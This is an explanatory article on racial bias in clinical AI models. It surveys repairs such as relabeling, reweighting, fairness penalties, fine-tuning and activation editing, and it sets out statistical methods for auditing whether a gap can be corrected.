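The surest way to correct the labels is to test a random sample of patients, whatever their charts suggest, and train the model on the results. This is expensive when the disease is rare. To find 100 cases of a disease that affects 2% of patients, a hospital would have to test about 5,000 people. Some will decline, and if mistrust of doctors makes sick Black patients more likely to decline, the new labels will miss more of their cases.

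A cheaper method uses what researchers know about whole populations. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (2025) treats patients without a diagnosis as unlabeled, not as healthy. The researchers gave some of them provisional labels, guided by how common the disease is in each racial group. In simplified form:

A hospital has 1,000 older Black patients, and 70 of them have a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Surveys suggest that about 140 should have that diagnosis. The model's developer therefore labels 70 more patients as ill, choosing the undiagnosed patients whose charts look most like those of the diagnosed ones.

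The researchers report that the provisional labels had low error rates in all racial and ethnic groups, and they credit these labels with part of the model's fairness. The disease rates add information only about groups, so identifying which individuals are ill still depends on their charts. If a Black patient's early symptoms were never recorded in her chart, she won't look like the diagnosed patients, and the label will go to someone else.

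### More patients, or more weight on the same ones

A model can also do badly for a group of patients because its training data included too few of them. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* (2026) points out that many collections of skin-cancer images consist mostly of lighter skin, which raises the risk of late or wrong diagnoses in people with darker skin. Training a model on new images of cancers on dark skin would give it examples that it lacked.

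Collecting them takes time, so developers often reuse the patients they have. Resampling repeats or drops patients until the groups reach the desired sizes. Reweighting keeps everyone once but counts some patients' errors more heavily. With L for the average error in a group and w for the weight on Black patients, the developer minimizes

w × L(Black) + (1 − w) × L(White)

In ordinary training, w is simply the Black share of the data. If that is 5%, a model that cannot fit both groups well will accept large errors for Black patients in return for a small improvement for White ones. Raising w changes that trade. A stricter method, group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), minimizes the error of whichever group is worse off:

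max[L(Black), L(White)]

None of these methods adds a patient, and the difference matters when the group is small. For example:

Suppose 20% of Black patients with certain symptoms have a disease. An estimate of that rate from 100 patients has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Collecting data from 900 more patients reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, but copying each of the original 100 records ten times leaves it at 4 points, because the copies repeat whatever was unusual about those 100 people.

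Adding more real patients does not correct a biased label either. Suppose doctors had diagnosed only 60% of the ill Black patients in this example, so that the recorded rate was 12% instead of 20%. With 100 patients, the estimate would be 12% with a standard error of about 3 points. With 10,000 patients, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points, so the developer would be much more confident in an estimate that was still 8 points too low.

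Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that bias can persist even in balanced collections, because some images are harder to read and labeling is inconsistent. Their review also covers artificial images, which developers generate for groups with few real ones. Adding these images has improved fairness in some tests, but the generators can also produce too few images of darker skin.

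Developers often cannot check the racial balance of their data. Of the 20 largest image collections that Queiroz and colleagues list, only three record race, and all three come from the United States.

### More informative measurements

Adding a measurement helps when patients have the same model inputs but different needs. For example, adding cystatin C to the kidney equations separated patients who had the same creatinine but different kidney function.

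The measurement can help more than a new threshold even if it is not very accurate. In the earlier example, 900 Black patients shared one low score and 140 of them had high needs. To reach 100 of those 140, the hospital had to flag 643 people at random. A test that detects 90% of patients with high needs and clears 90% of the others would flag 202 people, 126 of whom would have high needs.

The hospital would have to test all 900 to get this result. The test would also have to work about equally well in both racial groups, and pulse oximeters do not.

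### Fairness penalties

A fairness penalty acts during training, so it is easy to mistake for a repair of the data. The developer adds a charge for unequal errors to the quantity the model minimizes, for instance

training error + λ × |miss rate for Black patients − miss rate for White patients|

A larger λ gives more equality, usually at some cost in accuracy. Both terms depend only on the patients' charts, their race and the recorded label. True need appears in neither, which leads to a problem:

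In one city, 100 Black patients have a disease and doctors have diagnosed all of them. In another, 150 have it and doctors have diagnosed 100. If the two cities' records are identical, training with a fairness penalty produces the same model in both, even though the second city has 50 ill patients whom the model has learned to treat as healthy.

A biased label undermines a fairness penalty used in training, just as it undermines a threshold fitted to that label. A developer can correct for the bias only by bringing in a fact or an assumption from outside the records. Blum and Stangl, for example, assume that cases went missing at random and that both groups are equally ill. Where the label is sound, a penalty can help, though Cruz and Hardt found that adjusting thresholds after training did at least as well on tabular data.

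A study of clinical notes that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published in February 2026 shows how uneven the results can be. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, from the Toronto hospital network UHN, describes the work. The models inferred patients' race from health care providers' notes, an approach that could fill in the race missing from many records. The models' errors were therefore wrong guesses about race, not wrong treatments.

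The researchers tested several transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which read a record as one continuous text. They also tested a network that tracks which sentences belong to which note, and it was more accurate and fairer than the transformers. They then trained models with a penalty based on equalized odds.

In *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, one of the researchers explains that the penalty substantially narrowed the racial gaps in some transformers, mostly those with severe gaps to begin with. In others it reduced accuracy or made the model unstable. Even where the main gap narrowed, disparities persisted across combinations of race, sex and age. A penalty on race alone can easily miss these:

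A model makes errors for 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients, so the penalty is zero. But half of the Black patients are women, and the model makes errors for 16% of Black women and 4% of Black men.

Differences in group size did not fully explain the disparities, which also varied with how clinicians had written about patients. This fits the argument that a penalty cannot restore information missing from the notes. The post makes the stronger claim that no optimization strategy can fully repair inequities that arise in documentation. One study of one task cannot establish that, but the two-cities example shows why it is true whenever the records leave out information the model needs.

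Developers can also target combined groups directly. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) reports that this kept AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, within 0.01 of the original models' in two datasets. In one of them, a measure that depends more on how many flagged patients were actually admitted fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The models predict hospital admission, which is partly a doctor's decision and so, like cost, an imperfect guide to need.

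Narrowing the gap between groups may not benefit Black patients. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* (2026) tested three corrections, including one that acts during training, and each reduced the disparities with a slight loss of accuracy. In one type of heart failure, though, the original model missed Black patients less often than White patients, at 0.78 times the rate. That ratio could have moved toward 1 because the corrected model caught more White patients or because it missed more Black patients, which would be leveling down. Telling which happened requires the separate miss rates for each group.

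### Imaging models that use race as a shortcut

Imaging models can recognize a patient's race in an X-ray and may use it as a shortcut, which is a pattern that accompanies a disease in the training data for no clinical reason. If one hospital's data contain few Black patients with a collapsed lung, a model might learn to estimate a lower chance of collapsed lung whenever the X-ray looks like a Black patient's.

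Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test of this idea in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on one collection, MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the demographic trait, the training method and its settings. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from its internal features.

Models that contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed disease. The correlation between race information and the racial gap in missed fluid around the lungs was 0.71. This is what one would expect if the models used race to make the diagnosis, but it does not prove that they did, since something else in the training could have increased both.

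Yang and colleagues tried five corrections during training, among them resampling, GroupDRO and adversarial removal. The adversarial method trains a second network to guess the patient's race from the first network's features, and trains the features to make that guess fail:

minimize: disease error − λ × race-guessing error

On new patients from the original collection, the corrections worked well. Without them, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and adversarial removal could close that gap while keeping overall accuracy similar. But among models predicting "no finding", those with smaller racial gaps in error rates had larger racial gaps in calibration (correlation −0.64), in line with the conflict between equal error rates and calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

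The improvement often disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the researchers compared each model's fairness on the collection it was trained on with its fairness on other collections. In five combinations, models that were fairer on their own collection tended to be less fair on others, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. In contrast, the correlation for effusion and age was 0.98. Only two of the six collections record race, so the evidence on race comes from a single transfer between two American collections.

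Simple arithmetic shows why fairness may not transfer:

Gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + (rise in Black patients' error − rise in White patients' error)

A correction fitted at the old hospital affects the first term but may not affect the second. In the researchers' example, which concerns sex, a model wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate in its original dataset. In a new dataset, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

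Choosing the models that contained the least demographic information preserved fairness at new hospitals better than choosing those with the smallest fairness gaps at the original hospital. Of the six training methods, adversarial removal had the best average result. A developer can choose a model this way without data from the new hospital, but that hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

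Later work found similar problems in models that read microscope slides of tissue. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* (Caruso, Harvard Medical School, December 2025) describes a test of four such models across 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients.

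Unequal sample sizes only partly explained the gaps, because some appeared between groups of similar size. The models had also learned to rely on signs of mutations that are less common in some populations.

The researchers' correction, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning to train the model to emphasize differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes the reduction as "up to 88.5%", so 88% may be the best result rather than a typical one.

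FAIR-Path achieved this without new patients or new labels. The slides evidently contained enough information to tell the cancers apart in every group, but the original training had used it poorly. The models also learned from expert annotations of the slides, which are a much better guide to disease than health care spending is to illness. The team is now studying pathology AI at institutions with different patients and practices. Experience with X-rays suggests that the gains could shrink there.

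Larger and newer models still need such checks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one of these models on 48 findings in X-rays from Spain. The Spanish data do not record race, but the model's miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45.

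### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples. It adds information if the examples contain something the model had not learned, such as the correct diagnosis in a difficult case. Otherwise it mainly changes how the model uses what it has already learned.

In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on examples built from hard cases published by the medical journal JAMA. They rewrote each case with patients of different genders and ethnicities and balanced the groups. They trained one version on 1,409 examples to choose the right answer and another on 4,044 examples to explain it.

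Fine-tuning on balanced examples reduced some biases but could introduce others, particularly between ethnic groups. The researchers also found that a model could choose the correct answer for biased reasons, so an audit that checks only the answers can miss some bias.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, aimed more directly at the paired difference. Their method has five steps:

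1. A teacher model answers a medical question that does not mention the patient's demographics.
2. The teacher rewrites the question to include a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender.
3. The model under repair answers the rewritten question twice.
4. A program checks which of the two answers is closer in meaning to the teacher's, and marks it as the preferred one.
5. Further training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

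The last step minimizes

Loss = −log σ[(β/|w|) log P(w | x) − (β/|l|) log P(l | x) − γ]

x is the question, w the preferred answer, l the rejected one, and |w| and |l| their lengths. P is the probability that the model gives an answer, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the model responds to a difference, and γ sets how far ahead the preferred answer should be. Dividing by length keeps the model from favoring an answer just because it is short.

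Poulain and colleagues report that this method significantly reduced the biased patterns. It uses the answer to the neutral question as the standard, so nobody has to decide which answers are biased. But that answer comes from another language model reading the same case, so it cannot make up for an illness missing from the chart. The method can bring the paired difference close to zero without changing the need gap.

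Extra training on medical text seemed to make bias worse. Before the repair, the two medical models in the study, Meditron and OpenBioLLM, showed the most bias on almost all tasks. On questions about whether patients needed advanced imaging, OpenBioLLM's probability of a yes answer differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups on 6 of 10 questions, compared with 2 of 10 for the general-purpose Llama 3.1. On one question, OpenBioLLM's gap was 35 points.

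These figures overstate the typical effect of race because the groups are defined by both race and gender, and for each question the figures compare only the two groups that differ most. The differences also vary by task, and Meditron's were below 2 points on treatment questions. All four models were small and from 2023 or 2024. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model trained on medical text will treat patients more equally.

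### Editing a model's internal activations

If developers could find where a model represents race, they might be able to switch off that representation without changing the rest of the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict race from these numbers, as they did with the X-ray models. To test whether the model uses that information, they change the activations while it runs and see whether its answer changes.

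Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this by copying activations from one prompt to another. They gave the open model OLMo the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activations at the word "Male". They then asked for a description of a patient with multiple sclerosis, whom the model nearly always made female, and inserted the saved numbers. They measured the effect as

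(new probability of "male" − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

A rise from 10% to 55% would score 0.5, because it covers half the distance to certainty.

Information about gender was concentrated in one middle layer of the model. When the researchers inserted amplified activations there, the model made every patient male. Race was harder to change because it depended on both early and middle layers. Altering several neighboring layers at once worked better than altering one, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely.

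The technique can also be used to audit a model for bias. Ahsan and colleagues inserted "Black" or "White" activations while OLMo processed 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. The model predicted a risk of depression 8.25 percentage points more often with the Black activations, although the difference varied a lot between four wordings of the question. When they wrote the race in the prompt instead, the difference was 4.3 points.

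*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* also tested activation editing as a repair. When the researchers amplified the pattern that links Black identity with stigma in Google's Gemma 2 models, the share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. Because the amplification was so strong, the result does not show how often the pattern affects answers in normal use.

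Switching the pattern off worked fairly well when the models had to invent a patient. The table shows how many of the invented patients were Black.

| Condition | No correction | Fairness instruction | Pattern switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The result was different when the models judged cases, most of them from real hospital records. In five tests, the researchers compared versions of each case with a Black patient and a White patient. The largest difference was for fibroids, where the odds of answering "yes, at risk" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black patient. Switching off every race-related pattern the researchers could find lowered this ratio only to about 1.6, and it had no effect in three of the five tests.

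An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to suspect White patients. Here an output-level constraint worked better than an edit inside the model. The researchers suspect that the models mix race with clinical concepts in realistic cases, so removing one would damage the other.

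Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, reached a similar view with a different method. They had three open models predict patients' race from notes in which the only clue was a language or country. Llama 3.1 misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. They also found individual units in the models' last layers that were associated with race. They then reversed the effect of these units and amplified it fivefold.

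Editing the units tied to explicit racial terms corrected 100% of the notes that Qwen2.5 had misclassified, about 80% for Llama and 75% for Mistral. Units tied to countries and languages had less influence, and editing them left part of the original error. Hu and colleagues think other parts of the network compensate, because many of them carry the same indirect cues. Stronger edits made the results worse, and at twentyfold amplification Qwen2.5 gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

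The weak results for indirect cues matter most for medicine, because only 4.3% of the discharge summaries in the Gemma study mention race. Hu and colleagues tested their edits only on guessing race, so nobody knows whether the edits would change a diagnosis or treatment.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) looked for features that a model used to identify where a cancer began and that also helped predict race. It found few. Deleting them changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups and did not make the model noticeably fairer.

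### Repairs a hospital cannot make alone

Most of these repairs are available only to whoever controls the model. Poulain and colleagues note that changing a model's parameters often requires access to them and a lot of computing power. A hospital that rents a closed model usually lacks that access. Editing activations is even harder to arrange, because the hospital would need to intervene while the model runs.

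A hospital can sometimes fine-tune a vendor's model without having a copy of it. Benkirane and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning is also far cheaper than building a model, which only certain countries, institutions and companies can afford, according to Queiroz and colleagues. But the hospital would need examples with trustworthy answers, and it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the audit whenever the vendor replaced the model.

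A hospital that uses a risk tool can ask the vendor to train it on a different label. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can train a second model on its own measure of illness, as the researchers did in the care-management study, and use it to rank patients who have the same vendor score. The hospital will need that measurement for enough patients, including Black patients whom doctors would not ordinarily have tested.

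## How to measure whether a disadvantage can be corrected downstream

A hospital that finds a racial gap in a tool rarely knows in advance whether adjusting the outputs will be enough. It can find out by trying an adjustment and a better model on the same patients, in seven steps:

1. Measure patients' need with something the suspected bias did not affect.
2. Ask patients for their race instead of relying on a clerk's entry.
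3. Estimate the need gap.
4. Fit the best correction that uses only the existing outputs and race.
5. Train a comparison model on a better label or better data.
6. Apply both to new patients, with the same number of places to fill.
7. Report the residual gap and its margin of error.

### Running the test

The right measure of need depends on the suspected fault. A hospital can check an oximeter against arterial blood samples and a cost label against diagnoses, though blood tests from a random sample of patients would be a better check on the cost label. If some distortion remains, the hospital can test how much it matters. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an essay by Kusner and Loftus (2020) that recommends simulating the worst case of a bias nobody can observe directly. For example, a hospital could assume that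 doctors missed 10%, 20% or 30% more illness in Black patients and see whether the same repair still works best.

The need gap is hard to estimate from a few patients. If the number of illnesses per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5, then 100 Black and 100 White patients with similar scores give an estimate accurate to within about 0.7 illnesses. That is enough to detect the one-illness gap Obermeyer and colleagues found at the enrollment threshold, but not a gap half that size.

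To fit the correction, the hospital estimates the chance of high need (H = 1) for each score s and racial group a:

m(s, a) = P(H = 1 | S = s, A = a)

Within each group, the rule fills the available places in descending order of m, the probability that a patient has high need given their score and race. The expected number of high-need patients it reaches is the sum of m over the patients it chooses, so no other rule based on score and race can reach more, on average, with the same places. The rule shows the most that moving thresholds could achieve, though it may be illegal and the hospital need not intend to use it.

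The need gap cannot be the final measure because this correction removes it by design. Two patients with the same m have the same chance of high need, whatever their race. The tool may still find a smaller share of sick Black patients than of sick White patients. To rule out closing that gap by missing more sick White patients, the hospital should first set the lowest sensitivity it will accept for White patients.

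Suppose a hospital has 400 places for 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, with 200 in high need in each group, and will not let sensitivity for White patients fall below 75%. The results might look like this:

| Rule | White patients flagged | In high need | Black patients flagged | In high need | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 260 | 160 | 140 | 80 | 40 points |
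| Best correction of its scores | 210 | 150 | 190 | 100 | 25 points |
| Comparison model | 190 | 150 | 210 | 140 | 5 points |

The residual gap is 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 34. Better thresholds would help 20 more sick Black patients, but the comparison model would help another 40 without flagging more patients in total.

A downstream correction would be enough if the whole interval for its residual gap fell within a margin the hospital had set beforehand, such as 5 points either way. If the comparison model left as large a gap as the correction did, the new label or data would not fix the problem either, and the hospital might need a new measurement. The comparison model in the table looks much better, but its interval runs from −4 to 14 points, so the hospital could not yet say that the model had closed the gap. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side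 of the estimate would require about 600 high-need patients in each group, and to find that many at the rates in this example, the hospital would have to test about 3,000 people of each race.

The failure of a single threshold or prompt proves much less, because another might have worked. For thresholds, m gives the ceiling, but nobody can calculate a similar ceiling for prompts, since a new instruction makes the model process the whole chart again. In the study of triage teams, a fairness instruction to the final agent failed, while hiding race from every agent removed the paired difference. An auditor who wants to show that instructions do not work should try several at different points in the process, choose the best on one set of cases, and test it on another.

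### Finding the cause of a gap

If a gap remains, the hospital or vendor has to decide what to change. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in each group into three parts:

Error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. Bias has a narrow statistical meaning here: the error of a model that cannot fit a group's pattern, however many patients it learns from. Variance is the error that comes from the luck of which patients were in the training data. The gap between groups is then the sum of three differences:

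Gap = |(noise, Black − noise, White) + (bias, Black − bias, White) + (variance, Black − variance, White)|

A difference in bias calls for a more flexible model, and a difference in variance calls for more patients from the group that does worse. If the difference is in noise, the developer has to measure something new. For example:

A model is wrong for 18% of Black patients and 11% of White patients. Noise accounts for 10 points of the error for Black patients and 8 for White patients, bias for 2 points in each group, and variance for 6 points for Black patients and 1 for White patients. Variance therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 points between the groups, so collecting data from more Black patients would narrow the gap most. A more flexible model would not narrow it, because bias is the same in both groups.

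For yes-or-no predictions, the terms in the full formula can have negative weights, because a random change sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on random subsets of the data. Noise is harder to estimate, but a learning curve gives a rough idea of what more data would achieve. Chen and colleagues assume that each group's error falls with the number of patients n as

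Error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited patients. If α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.12, the error is 16% with 400 patients and 14% with 1,600, and it never falls below 12%. If δ for White patients is 0.09, 3 points of the gap will remain however many patients the developer adds.

Chen and colleagues applied this method to clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston, of whom 8.8% were Black. They trained a model to predict who would die in the hospital. Death rates were similar for Black and Hispanic patients (10.9% and 10.3%), but the model's error rates for the two groups differed widely. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank as the researchers added patients. The researchers also sorted the notes by topic to find the widest gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. This suggests a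 developer should start with cancer patients when looking for a missing measurement or collecting more cases.

When a model that used census data to identify high earners was trained on 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners it missed shrank by 40%. A developer who had imposed a fairness constraint on the model trained with the smaller set might have given up accuracy to fix a problem that more data would have reduced.

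The formula also shows when equal errors require leveling down, which means predicting less accurately for at least one group than the inputs allow. This happens when noise differs between the groups, because bias or variance must then offset the difference. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to do this by randomizing clinical severity scores. The alternative is to collect more information about the patients.

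The analysis does not cover biased labels, so an auditor who suspects that a label is biased has to calculate the errors against an independent measure of need.

### What no model can do with the same data

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, divide the problem in two. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the distribution of the data. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made while developing the model, and a better model could remove it. They separate the two by calculating a frontier, the highest accuracy that any model could reach with the same inputs while keeping the gap between groups below a chosen limit α:

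Frontier(α) = the largest P(prediction = label) over all models with gap ≤ α

The distance between a real model and the frontier measures epistemic discrimination.

Nobody can try every model, so the researchers search over tables of error rates, which list how often each group gets each prediction for each true label. No model can produce many of these tables, because the inputs contain too little information. Blackwell's theorem on comparing signals gives the conditions that a possible table must meet. The algorithm finds the most accurate table that satisfies the conditions imposed so far, looks for a condition that the table violates, adds that condition and repeats. Without these conditions, the upper bound on accuracy was close to perfect, which would have been no use to a developer.

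The result is an upper bound, and any fairness method that someone has run gives a lower bound. On two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, the two bounds were nearly equal, so better fairness methods could gain little on those data.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by randomly deleting entries from the reoffending data. They deleted 10% of the entries for White defendants and 10%, 50% or 70% of those for Black defendants, then filled each blank with the most common value. As they deleted more of the Black defendants' data, both the frontier and the accuracy of an existing fairness method fell. The same should happen in medicine if Black patients' charts have more blanks than White patients'.

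The frontier applies to every model that uses the same inputs, including one trained from scratch. The correction based on m uses only the score and race, so it usually achieves less. A hospital that calculated both could learn whether retraining would help:

Suppose the best correction to the score catches 50% of sick Black patients. If no model using the same charts could catch more than 53% under the same conditions, retraining would gain at most 3 percentage points. If that limit is 75% instead, the charts contain information that is missing from the score, and a new model could use it.

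A disadvantage that is "inherent in the data" is not necessarily permanent, because a new blood test changes the data and moves the frontier. Wang and colleagues also measure accuracy against the recorded label, so the same caution about labels applies.

### The instability floor in language models

Audits of language models also need to measure how often a model gives different answers to identical text. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving an agent 16 invented cases. For each patient, the agent chose a triage level, ordered tests, read the results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed treatment and documented the visit. The researchers ran every case ten times with the same patient description and compared each pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

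The decision differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, which gives an instability floor of 8.7%. The floor varied widely between decisions. It was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the agent no criteria. All the instability came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Qwen3 and Phi-3 Mini, the two smallest models of known size, were at opposite ends of that range, so an auditor cannot infer a model's floor from its size or from another model's floor. The floor also depends on the settings. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed all disagreement in three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave differing answers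 in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the main agent's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%.

A short derivation shows how the floor relates to the flip rate. Let p be the probability that a model recommends a treatment when the patient is White, and q the probability when the same patient is Black. If the answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

Flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

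Two answers about the White patient differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers about the Black patient differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is

Average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². Therefore

Expected flip rate = average floor + (q − p)²

For example:

A model recommends a scan with probability 0.3 for the White patient and 0.4 for the Black patient. The floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The squared effect is 0.1² = 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46.

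A difference of 10 percentage points in who gets a scan would matter a great deal to patients, but it raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence that a model treats the races equally. The auditor also has to measure the floor for both versions of the patient. If the probability of a scan is 0.6 for the White version and 0.7 for the other, the flip rate is 0.46, which is below the White version's floor of 0.48. An auditor who measured only that floor would miss the 10-point difference.

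Without a floor, researchers can just as easily find bias where there may be none. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 6 of 24 decisions changed when they changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, and 5 of 24 changed when they repeated the original description. One of the prompts also differed in wording between the versions, so the researchers draw no conclusion about race from the pilot.

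The formula assumes independent answers, but many audits break that assumption by using the same random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, for both patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that, with race and sex stated, one Mistral model changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1% of pairs when only the seed changed, 7.6% when only the patient's identity changed, and 18.8% when both changed. The like-for-like comparison is between 18.8% and 17.1%, because the seed changed in both cases. Comparing 7.6% with 17.1% would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model's decisions more stable.

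*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit of gender bias in emergency triage by the same researchers, Young and Matthews, found flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in five models. They measured the floor for only one model, and used a different hosting service than in the main test. The floor depends on how a model is run, so it is hard to tell how much of each flip rate was due to gender.

### Testing the direction of the changes

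A signed paired test is better at detecting a consistent difference because it keeps the direction of each change. The auditor counts the cases in which only the Black patient got the recommendation and those in which only the White patient did. If race has no effect, both outcomes are equally likely, however unstable the model is. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For example:

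Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 cases twice each, changing only the patient's race, and the model recommends a scan with probability 0.3 for White patients and 0.4 for Black patients. The recommendations differ in about 460 pairs. Only the Black patient gets the scan in about 280 of these, and only the White patient in about 180. If race had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 audits. The flip rate of 46%, however, is indistinguishable from the floor of 45% expected from random variation alone.

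The test needs only one run per version of each case, but it needs many cases. If only four pairs differ, the p-value is 0.125 even when all four differ in the same direction. If 8.7% of pairs differ when race has no effect, an auditor would need 289 cases to expect 25 differing pairs from that variation alone.

Effects in opposite directions can still cancel out, and the auditor has to run each version many times to find effects in particular cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order, reporting the floor separately for each decision, and using the same settings as the hospital that will run the model. These methods measure a paired difference, not a need gap.

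### Finding the stage where a gap arises

When a system has several parts, its final answer does not show which of them to repair. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) examined an agent that answers questions about chest X-rays. A language model directs the agent and calls tools, such as a classifier that names diseases or a segmentation tool that outlines organs. The study compared men with women and younger with older patients, but did not test race.

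The researchers compared accuracy between groups in cases where the agent had used a given tool, and the order in which the agent called its tools for each group. They also compared the written answers for quality of reasoning, expressions of doubt and mentions of the patient's age or sex.

Overall accuracy usually differed by less than 4 percentage points between groups. But the difference reached 50 points in the worst case when the agent had the segmentation tool's output, and stayed close to zero when it had the classifier's. On a second set of questions, the largest gaps came with the image display tool. An audit of the final answers alone would have missed these differences.

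This method can suggest where a gap comes from but does not prove what caused it. If the agent used the segmentation tool mainly for harder questions about women, the tool would seem biased even if it worked equally well for everyone. When many tools and models are compared, the worst result is also the most likely to be partly due to chance. A stronger test would be to replace one tool's output with a correct one and check whether the gap closes. The study of triage teams was easier to interpret because it recorded the agents' answers before they conferred, and those answers already differed by race.

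### How far the main studies went

The table shows how much of the seven-step test some of the main studies completed.

| Study | Independent measure of need | Race | Need gap | Best correction of outputs | Better label or data | Equal capacity | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues (care management) | Partly | Self-reported | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inker and colleagues (kidney equations) | Yes | From pooled studies | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
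| Martin and colleagues (oximeters) | Yes | Skin tone measured | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues (intensive care) | Yes (death) | Self-reported | No (error rates) | No | Partly (more patients) | No | No |
| Cruz and Hardt (11,000 models) | No | Survey answers | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Triage teams | No | Assigned | No | No | No | No | No |
| Young and Matthews (pain) | No | Assigned | No | No | No | No | No |

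None of these studies reported a residual gap. The two language-model audits score worst because they were designed to measure a paired difference. They measured it carefully, and the pain audit also reported its floors and the smallest differences it could detect.

Obermeyer and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a disadvantage can be corrected downstream. In their comparison of labels, the standard error for the Black share of each top group was only about 0.3 percentage points. They also had the data to fit the best correction, but their simulated swaps used information beyond the scores and race. They showed that changing the label helps a great deal, but not how much of that gain a lower threshold for Black patients would have achieved.

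The kidney study has a similar gap. The 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function with its race multiplier of 1.159 and underestimated it without one, so a multiplier of about 1.10 would have brought the typical error close to zero. The newer equation, which adds a second blood marker, should be compared with this output-level correction.

### Whether the data exist

Few hospitals could run the full test today. Many have no record of race for a large share of their patients, and almost none screen a random sample of people for illnesses nobody suspects. Researchers who have such samples, for instance from health surveys that include blood tests, usually lack the scores a commercial tool would have given the same people.

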